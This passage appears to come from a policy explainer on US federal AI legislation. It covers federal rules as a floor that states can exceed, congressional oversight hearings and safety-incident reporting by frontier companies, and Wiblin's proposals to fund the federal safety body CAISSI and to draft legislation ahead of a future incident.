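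A federal law that overrides state rules without replacing them now looks unlikely, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei takes the same position. A federal minimum removes the lighter package's main attraction for companies that want one set of rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, is more optimistic about a compromise. He argues that a veto threat favours modest legislation that addresses the main concerns without slowing innovation.

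Congress can do some things without the president's agreement. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, National Law Review reports. From January they will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Wiblin would ask the companies what models they are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing test results. He also suggests funding CAISSI, the federal AI safety body, through spending bills that a president can't easily veto. He expects any regulator to be housed there.

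Hearings and funding would give a future agency better information and more staff, but they would not give it the power to block a model. Wiblin guesses that a veto-proof majority would support that power only after another incident at least as shocking as the break-in at Hugging Face. If one happens, he expects lawmakers to act quickly and angrily, with little time to study the details, so he wants people to draft good legislation now.
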